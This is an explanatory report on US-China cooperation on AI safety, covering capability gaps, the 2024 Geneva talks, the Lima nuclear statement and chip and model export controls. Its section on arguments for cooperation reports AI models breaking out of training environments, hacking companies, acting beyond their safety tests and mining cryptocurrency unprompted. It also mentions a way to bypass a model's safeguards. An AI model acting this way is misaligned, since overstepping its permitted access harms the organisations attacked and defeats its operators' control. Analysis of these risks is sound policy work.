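# US-China cooperation on AI safety, and why each side blames the other for the lack of it

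## Why AI safety is said to depend on the United States and China

American and Chinese companies build almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of the dangers these systems pose, such as biological weapons made with their help or software that escapes its operators' control, would cross national borders. Many experts and some officials in both countries therefore think the two governments have to deal with these dangers together. So far they have done little together, and each blames the other.

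*A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) appeared on 17 September, a week before China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited President Donald Trump in Washington. It describes alarm in both countries. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, had just warned that the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, could turn software flaws into weapons against Chinese infrastructure. American executives said that avoiding the worst outcomes would require some cooperation with China. Yet American officials were accusing China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and China was accusing the United States of trying to monopolize the industry. Chinese officials had said in May that the two countries would pursue a dialogue on AI, but little had come of it.

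Trump shared only some of the alarm. He told reporters on 13 September that unnamed "negative forces" were bringing up dangers that would never happen, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). In November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said "we have to be very careful" with the technology but rejected any "globalist regulation" of it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

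By then he had also changed AI's official name. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, as IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) notes. In American statements since then, "SI" refers to AI of every kind. Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system far more capable than any human.

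### How far apart the two countries are

Whether the United States needs China's help with AI safety depends partly on how far Chinese developers are behind American ones. If they were ten years behind, American rules alone would cover nearly every dangerous model for a long time. If they are a few months behind, a Chinese company may soon offer a capability that American companies decide to withhold.

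The comparison usually concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most American frontier models are closed, meaning customers use them through the company's service without getting a copy. Chinese companies more often release open-weight models. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who downloads them can run or alter the model. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. For safety, the release of the weights matters most, because a company can withdraw or repair a closed model but cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

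In a *60 Minutes* interview after the November 2026 midterm elections, Trump said China was "one year behind us" (Freedom Bunker, *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes*, 2026). In the quoted remarks, he did not explain how he measured the gap. In January he had said only that the United States led "by a lot", while the experts PolitiFact interviewed put the lead at a matter of months (*Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*).

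*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more exact figure. It takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which places models from different years on one scale, and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, with 337 points, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so the figure depends heavily on the date of counting.

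Raschka's figure and Trump's do not necessarily conflict. Raschka compares only public models, and he warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. He also leaves out Chinese models whose weights are secret. Trump may have been referring to unreleased American systems, to chips, or to nothing specific.

Other estimates mostly fall between the two. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, and adds two months because American companies hold their best models back for longer. Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in July 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox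 browser, estimated a gap of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete, measured in human working time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The estimated lag of open models can double depending on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put them four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. A likely reason is that developers, knowingly or not, fit their models to questions they can see. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi similarly suspected that an earlier Moonshot model had excellent benchmark results but performed less well in practical use, and that its true lag was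 perhaps six months.

The gap in compute, the processing power used to train and run models, is much wider than the gap in these scores. American export controls, which ban or require a license for the sale of listed goods and technology to foreign buyers, keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* gives a ratio of seven to one, apparently for the two countries as a whole. Based on past trends, a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese labs make up half of that lead through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another, usually more capable one.

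Trump's estimate of a one-year lead is thus close to what compute alone would predict, but longer than any of these measurements of public models. It falls within the range given by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who told PolitiFact that a Chinese company matches the best new American model in roughly six to 18 months. But no published benchmark supports planning policy around a one-year lead.

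### What people mean by cooperation

"Cooperation on AI safety" can mean four different things, which require very different amounts of trust. Exchanging information about risks and how to handle them requires the least. Governments can do this in official dialogue, which diplomats call track one, and experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments can do it in track-two dialogue.

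A second kind of cooperation is for one government to warn the other about a serious AI accident over an agreed line, called an incident channel. Diplomats would class this as a confidence-building measure, a limited step that reduces fear and misunderstanding without restricting anyone's capabilities.

Under common testing standards, both countries would measure the same dangers in the same way, for example whether a model gives real help to someone making a pathogen. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, suggested to Hindustan Times that each side could start modestly by publishing evaluations of its new models after release.

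Agreed limits on AI development would require the most cooperation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. He has spoken of a joint "speed limit" on AI progress and conceded that it would be very hard to get. Limits also need verification, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping the agreement without relying on trust.

People who seem to disagree about cooperation are often talking about different items on this list. When David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, told Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", he was talking about limits. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a Beijing conference that the two countries should build up dialogue because the need for cooperation was growing. Both men could be right. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, asked for less than limits or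 dialogue. She told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi only needed to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, which would give others room to work.

Xi uses the word "cooperation" even more broadly. In a July speech quoted by The Daily Jagran, his "symphony of international cooperation" was largely about open-source AI and help for developing countries. This means cooperating to spread the technology, so an American official who wants to discuss dangerous capabilities may think Xi is changing the subject.

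### Arguments for cooperating

Criminals and terrorists threaten both countries, and neither government gains if they succeed. Hindustan Times lists biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups and hackers crippling national infrastructure among the risks on which negotiators hoped to agree. A group that cannot get help from a well-guarded American model can try a Chinese one whose weights are free to download, or the reverse. This is probably the easiest of the arguments to accept, but it applies less widely than it seems to, because a shared interest in stopping hackers helps little where each government suspects the other of being the attacker. Chen Yixin, for example, directed his warning at "hostile forces" and "certain countries".

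Accidents raise a different problem, because the victim may mistake them for attacks. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. The companies involved could telephone one another. If the target had been a Chinese power company, its engineers would have seen a skilled intrusion coming from American servers, and they would have had no quick way to tell a runaway test from an American intelligence operation. A prompt warning could clear up the confusion if a channel existed and the Chinese side believed the warning.

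*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that as companies approach systems that match or exceed human ability, neither government will know how close the other is to building them, and that this uncertainty could lead one of them to consider a pre-emptive attack on the other's data centres. The essay is a polemic against American export controls, and its scenario is speculation. But its narrower point, that a government without reliable information may act on a false belief about its rival's progress, does not depend on either.

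Another risk is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. A system that could copy itself across the internet could spread beyond the country where it was made. The 2026 incidents do not prove that AI has reached that point, but they involved developers in both countries. The German Marshall Fund notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was among the models that acted outside the intended scope of their safety tests. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, had earlier disclosed that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being told to. In September a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control".

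Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, ask whether AI safety fits economists' idea of a public good, and look for lessons in climate change, nuclear safety and global health. A public good benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing, so each party is tempted to leave the work to others. Loss of control may be a harder problem than climate change in one respect. Large emissions cuts by one country help even if another does nothing, whereas a single careless developer might undo everyone else's care.

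The most common argument in Washington rests on fear of China. Trump told *60 Minutes* that "we're racing China, and that makes it worth the risk". Amodei, who wants a slowdown, writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, the United States would feel safe slowing down only with some assurance about China's behaviour.

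This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. The comparison holds only if both governments would rather hold back together than race. A leader who expects to win, and who thinks winning will help deal with the dangers, does not have that preference. Trump has said both things. There is less evidence about the Chinese government's preference. Hindustan Times describes Chinese labs as no less intent on superintelligence than American ones, but the labs' aims don't show what Xi would accept.

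Former American officials add a simpler reason to talk, which is to learn what China is doing. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a July event at which Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going". This argument is attractive because it doesn't require goodwill. But Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, which gives Chinese officials who read her remarks another reason to send people who will say nothing.

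### Objections and replies

Trump objects that restraint hands the lead to China. This objection applies to limits on development but hardly at all to other kinds of cooperation, since a telephone line for accidents, for example, wouldn't slow anyone's research. ChinaTalk disputes the objection even for limits on development. Chinese labs follow American ones by distilling their models and copying methods that already work. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a large cut in compute would reduce capability by less than one might expect.

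These estimates rest on little evidence, as ChinaTalk admits of the distillation figures. They also weaken the case for an agreement. If the United States can slow down and stay ahead, it can regulate its own companies without asking China for anything, as ChinaTalk concludes. Someone who believes that cooperation is necessary has to argue either that the American lead is too small to allow a slowdown or that Chinese models will become dangerous even if the United States slows down. The second argument seems stronger, because an American slowdown might delay those models but would not make them safe.

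David Sacks, who contrasted AI with the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union, objected that nobody could check whether China kept its promises. Hindustan Times also treats independent verification as essential to any binding agreement and a long way off. The objection is much stronger against limits than against lesser forms of cooperation. A government that hears nothing over an incident channel is no worse off than it would be without one, though it would have to guard against false messages. Test results can already be partly checked, because American researchers can download a Chinese open-weight model and run the tests themselves. Chinese researchers cannot do the same with a closed American model, and neither side can test a model that the other keeps secret.

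Each side also suspects the other of using safety talks as a cover for other aims. American officials allege that China sends spies to track-two meetings, and they fear that exchanges on safety will help Chinese labs catch up. Hindustan Times reports the spying allegation without giving evidence for it. Chinese officials worry that safety is a pretext for keeping China behind. They can cite Amodei's September essay, which combines a call for a slowdown with one for continued restrictions on chip sales to China. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It is weak evidence of official intent, because Amodei runs a company that competes with Chinese labs and does not speak for the American government, whose president rejected his proposal the next day. But it shows why a Chinese reader might find it hard to separate calls for a slowdown from attempts to hold China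 back.

Both fears are reasons to be careful about what to discuss. A competitor would gain much less from a report that a model has broken out of its test environment than from a method for training a better model. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing recommends starting with shared concerns about rogue models and agents, and Chinese officials have signalled that they are open to sharing information on safety incidents. The Chinese position on rules for companies is firmer. Yuyuantantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, wrote before the September summit that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that its safety rules also bind American companies.

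## The Geneva talks of May 2024 and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons

The two governments first tried official talks on AI under President Joe Biden. In November 2023 he met Xi in Woodside, near San Francisco, and they agreed to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks", according to the American summary archived by the American Presidency Project. The Chinese statement was vaguer, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted, and neither government explained what the talks would cover.

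Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, believes Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were sincere. He recalls in The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that both accepted the need for some cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

Wang and the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, did not agree on a first meeting until April 2024, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024). Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024) reports that American officials told reporters beforehand that they wanted to exchange views on technical risks and were not seeking a joint statement. The officials also said that American "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation".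 This excluded the limits on chip sales, which the Chinese side probably most wanted to discuss.

### What each government said about Geneva

Each government published a readout, an official summary of the meeting. Both described the discussion as constructive and said the delegations had compared their ways of managing AI risk. Each also reported one complaint of its own.

The Americans complained about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The White House gave no examples. A former international lawyer who writes the newsletter Geopolitechs guessed that the Americans meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and that they had voters in mind with an election approaching.

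China complained about American "restrictions and repression" in AI, in the official English readout carried by CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Geopolitechs translated the phrase more mildly, as "restrictions and pressure". The readout did not name chips, but American export controls were the obvious target.

The two governments also disagreed about where global rules for AI should come from. China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel. The White House spoke of building "global consensus" and did not mention the United Nations.

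Both sides used a meeting about AI risk to raise older grievances, but later American accounts tend to mention only China's. The Times, citing four people who attended, reports that the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. The second claim is well supported. China-US Focus reported in June 2024 that the Chinese representatives had tried to reverse the limits on technology transfers, and China's own readout records the complaint. But the only participant The Times names is Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department, and its story leaves out the American complaint about misuse. It also says the Americans arrived with "high hopes", which is hard to reconcile with the low expectations their officials had given reporters.

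### Why Geneva led to so little

In Geneva the two sides exchanged views, which roughly met the standard American officials had set beforehand. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the meeting had no significant results but writes that it identified areas of risk needing further work. The failure was that no second meeting followed.

Several analysts blame the choice of delegates. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion turned to politics and trade. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gives much the same account and adds that the Chinese delegates were there to get export controls lifted.

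The published lists of participants only partly fit this account. The White House and the Chinese readout, as translated by Geopolitechs, both list China's science ministry, industry ministry, internet regulator and state planning commission, alongside the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. China therefore sent officials from agencies with technical responsibilities, although the lists don't show whether they were engineers or administrators.

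However, the leader of the Chinese delegation was a diplomat, Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The ministry's arms control department normally handles international negotiations on AI, but it did not lead these talks. Geopolitechs inferred that China saw the meeting, like earlier talks on climate change, mainly as a way to manage relations with the United States, and that AI safety came second. This seems to describe the mismatch better than "experts against politicians".

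Accounts also differ on the American delegation's expertise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that generalists staffed the talks on both sides, and that neither country had an institution with both the skill to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. The two American leaders, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, held technology posts, but such posts do not necessarily require technical training. The Commerce Department also took part. It housed the AI Safety Institute, the government's main body for testing models, but the White House did not say whether anyone from the institute went to Geneva. Without the names of the other delegates, it is hard to tell which account is right.

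MacCarthy and Schonander are probably wrong that the Geneva meeting focused on military uses of AI. American officials had presented it as part of a civilian discussion of AI safety, and neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants.

Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, blames poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast, he called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. A discrepancy over who would lead the Chinese delegation gives him some support. American officials had told reporters that China's planning commission would lead it jointly with the Foreign Ministry, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024), but the Chinese readout names Yang as the only Chinese chair.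 Either the plan changed in the last few days or the Americans had misunderstood it.

Poor preparation could also explain the mismatch between the delegations, since governments that have not agreed on a subject will struggle to choose matching delegates. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the Americans had publicly ruled out negotiating their technology controls. The Chinese delegates can hardly have expected to negotiate them, but they may have wanted their complaint on the record anyway.

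The two countries also had different worries. Geopolitechs gives a first-hand account of several expert discussions on AI governance in the months before Geneva. The American experts mostly wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously. Most of the Chinese experts were concerned about China's right to develop AI and the reach of American sanctions. Some of them thought China was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had to submit to safety evaluations while American companies had only made voluntary promises.

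Sullivan similarly told The Times that Chinese officials found talk of losing control of AI "a bit abstract", because China was focusing on practical applications. Remler doubts that China was as uninterested in the most advanced systems, or as unaware of their risks, as it claimed. If Sullivan is right, better-matched delegations would have had a more useful conversation but still disagreed about which problem was urgent.

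### The nuclear statement in Lima

After Sullivan visited Wang near Beijing in August 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that the two governments had agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". That round never took place under Biden. Instead, Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November.

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) contains the same words. After the Geneva talks, by contrast, each government wrote its own account.

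The United States had been seeking this agreement for some time. It had made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022 (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*) and had publicly urged China and Russia to follow. China resisted. At a briefing in Lima, a reporter noted that only a few months earlier China had refused to sign a text from a Seoul conference that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not explain the change, saying only that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did (White House, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*).

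The statement most likely succeeded because it required neither country to change what it was doing. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and that the negotiation was about when and how to say so. The American policy was already public. China's was less clear, but Sullivan told reporters he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI.

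The statement could do without verification because neither side had given up a weapon or a line of research in return for the other's promise. If China later broke its word, the United States would face a new danger, but it would not have weakened itself by trusting China.

Although neither country gave anything up, China did separate itself from Russia on a nuclear question by agreeing. Sullivan writes that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, and that Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. He says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, though he told PBS it took nearly a year. He has an interest in making the achievement look difficult, but China's refusal to sign the Seoul text suggests that it was not easy.

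The dispute over chips did not prevent the agreement. At the same meeting, Xi criticised "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a small number of technologies, and Biden defended the controls. The agreement counts against the idea that China will not agree to anything on AI while export controls remain. It also supports Hass's point about preparation, because officials had agreed on the sentence before the leaders met.

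The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but some descriptions make it sound broader. The Times, for example, writes that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That term normally includes the systems that detect an attack, pass on warnings and present options to a leader. The statement does not rule out AI in any of these systems. A president could base the final decision on a false warning from an AI system, and that decision would still literally be under human control.

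Neither government defined "human control" or set up any way to check it. On other military uses of AI, the leaders promised only to be "prudent and responsible", which gives no test for whether a particular weapon is acceptable. The statement also does not address the Americans' main worries in Geneva, such as a civilian model escaping its developer's control. But Asia Society still described it in mid-2026 as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

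### Why the talks lapsed

Trump had won the presidential election eleven days before the Lima meeting. When reporters asked Sullivan whether the new administration would carry out the agreement on AI, he said he had received no assurances. He later told The Times that he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but that the team took a much more hands-off view of AI and "didn't seem particularly interested".

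Sullivan was describing his political opponents, but other evidence supports him. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety soon after taking office, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned a Paris summit that too much regulation could paralyse AI development. In April, Camp and Bachman, writing for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, noted that the administration had still not said whether it would continue the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Washington as "relatively lukewarm" about a safety dialogue in this period, while the two governments argued mainly about chips and computing power.

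Asia Society's explanation is less political. It argues that the channel disappeared mainly because it depended on diplomats and White House staff, who change with the president, rather than on technical institutions. The State Department post that Center had held did not survive the transition, while the AI Safety Institute did, under a new name. This partly supports the argument. A technical institute might have kept up contacts with Chinese counterparts if the White House had allowed it, but little suggests that the White House wanted them in 2025.

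The two governments had agreed in principle to a second round of talks, but they did not hold one in the eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration. Biden was still in office, so the change of president does not explain that delay. Xi and Wang were in no hurry, by Sullivan's account, and the Americans were unwilling to discuss the restrictions that China kept raising. Both governments seem responsible for that first delay. Most of the available evidence suggests that Washington was responsible for the lack of talks in 2025, although much of it comes from Americans, and China's lack of urgency may have made the talks easier to drop. Trump and Xi did not agree to start a new official dialogue until May 2026.

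## Export controls on AI chips and AI technology

The restrictions that Chinese delegates complained about in Geneva date from 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, said it was targeting chips "critical for military advantage". It has revised the rules several times since, often because companies had found a legal way around them. In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on AI.

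### How the American rules measure a chip

The American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is how many trillions of operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length corrects for that.

Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

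The 2022 rule covered only chips that combined a high score with fast links to other chips, since training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Nvidia responded by making versions with slower links for Chinese customers. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the bureau therefore stopped using link speed in October 2023 and added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Without this test, a manufacturer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones that each stayed under the limit. The revision also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries.

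Exporters can apply for a license to sell such chips to China, but until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this for mid-range chips, including the H200. The bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the presumption of refusal still applies to it.

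The exporter may ship the chips only if doing so does not delay American customers' orders and total shipments of the product to China do not exceed half of what the company ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

These easier terms apply only to exports from the United States to China itself. A company in Beijing may get H200s for a data centre at home, while the bureau will presumably refuse the same chips to the company's subsidiary in Singapore. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that foreign subsidiaries still needed a license, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). Some companies had doubted this.

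### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies could avoid much of the effect of US chip controls by renting computing power abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as sales to China fell. Data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, who never took possession of the chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

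The bureau reversed that position in a rule it announced on 16 November 2026 and put into force three days later. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work. It also applies to chips already installed. Data centres that were serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

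About 758 H200s would reach the limit. If they ran at 40% of their maximum speed on 8-bit numbers, they would need just over a year to train a model on the scale of the largest Chinese ones so far. The limit therefore leaves enough computing power for research and for serving a moderate number of users, but makes training a frontier model on rented chips impractical without a license.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence | Nvidia H200 |
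|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800 or more, or less for dense chips | License needed to sell to China | 15,832 |
| January 2026 | TPP under 21,000 and memory speed under 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review for exports to China | 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s |
| November 2026 | Over 12 million TPP for Chinese companies at one data centre or a linked group | License needed to supply or continue the service | About 758 chips |

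Under the new rule, data centres can still run recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, for Chinese companies if they file a report. The bureau will consider other applications case by case. It now also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

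A court may strike down some or all of the rule if it is challenged. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. Congress has not passed the bill. The bureau also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, an unusual disclosure that the law firm takes as evidence of disagreement inside the government.

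Another dispute is over whether past rentals of AI chips to Chinese companies were legal. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* ridicules the bureau for maintaining that they had been illegal since 2023. By WilmerHale's account, the bureau claims only that the older rule applied when a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. That claim is easier to defend, but it still leaves some data centre operators liable for contracts they may have thought were lawful.

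### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the American government applied export controls to AI models themselves. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not comply without disabling both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

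The government's letter did not explain the danger in detail, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had found only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, nearly all releases would stop. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish the evidence that would settle the matter.

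On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander wrote two weeks later that Mythos 5 was still restricted to approved American users, which conflicts with Lutnick's letter, at least on export controls.

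The order probably had little effect on Chinese companies, because Anthropic had already barred users in China, and companies anywhere that were majority-owned by Chinese entities, in September 2025. The customers who lost access were mainly Americans and people in countries friendly to the United States. But the order showed that Washington could treat access to a model as an export at a few hours' notice, without a standing rule on models.

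The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models and set worldwide limits on chip exports. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally cancelled it in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

### China's draft controls

By contrast, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed on 16 October 2026 to add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require licenses for the other 26. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

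The limits on large models are the most important part for frontier AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a license to export a model's weights or the private technology behind it if the model met any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights.
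- It ranks in the world's top ten on some recognised measure, such as performance, usage or safety.

The first figure also appeared in Biden's cancelled rule. No Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, as far as outside researchers could estimate. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that figure. The second test covers more Chinese models, because Chinese companies often save compute by building very large models that use only a small part of the network for each task. Four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The third test is so vague that an official could probably apply it to any prominent model.

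The draft has generous exceptions. In answers to reporters reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Commerce Ministry said that technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. New open-source releases would get automatic licenses. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, which the ministry does not consider exporting the technology. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines would count as an export.

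This makes the Chinese draft milder than the American order of June, which stopped people from using a model at all. It also limits what the draft could do for safety. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but the draft hardly restricts the publication of model weights, and downloading published weights is the easiest way for a criminal to get a powerful Chinese model. The stronger safety measure is a ban on exporting technology for generating and modifying malicious code with AI. The draft would also require licenses for AI tools that help find software flaws.

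Commercial motives explain other parts of the draft better. A Chinese company would need permission to transfer ownership or control of a listed technology to a foreigner. ChinaTalk connects this rule with Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta before Chinese regulators reversed the sale. The draft also covers chip designs. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors said that China had chosen industries where it held "a growing edge".

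A requirement that companies register exports of any of the 40 technologies beforehand took effect immediately and lasts until the ministries adopt a final list. It also covers exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a requirement in earlier revisions and thinks the government is collecting information before it decides what to license.

### What each government says the controls are for

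American officials justify the chip controls as a way to protect military security and keep the American lead in technology. In the H200 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cites the need to maintain "the United States' technological superiority" and says the rule's conditions are meant to keep the buying country's computing capability from exceeding America's. The bureau does not argue that a lead would give anyone time to make AI safer.

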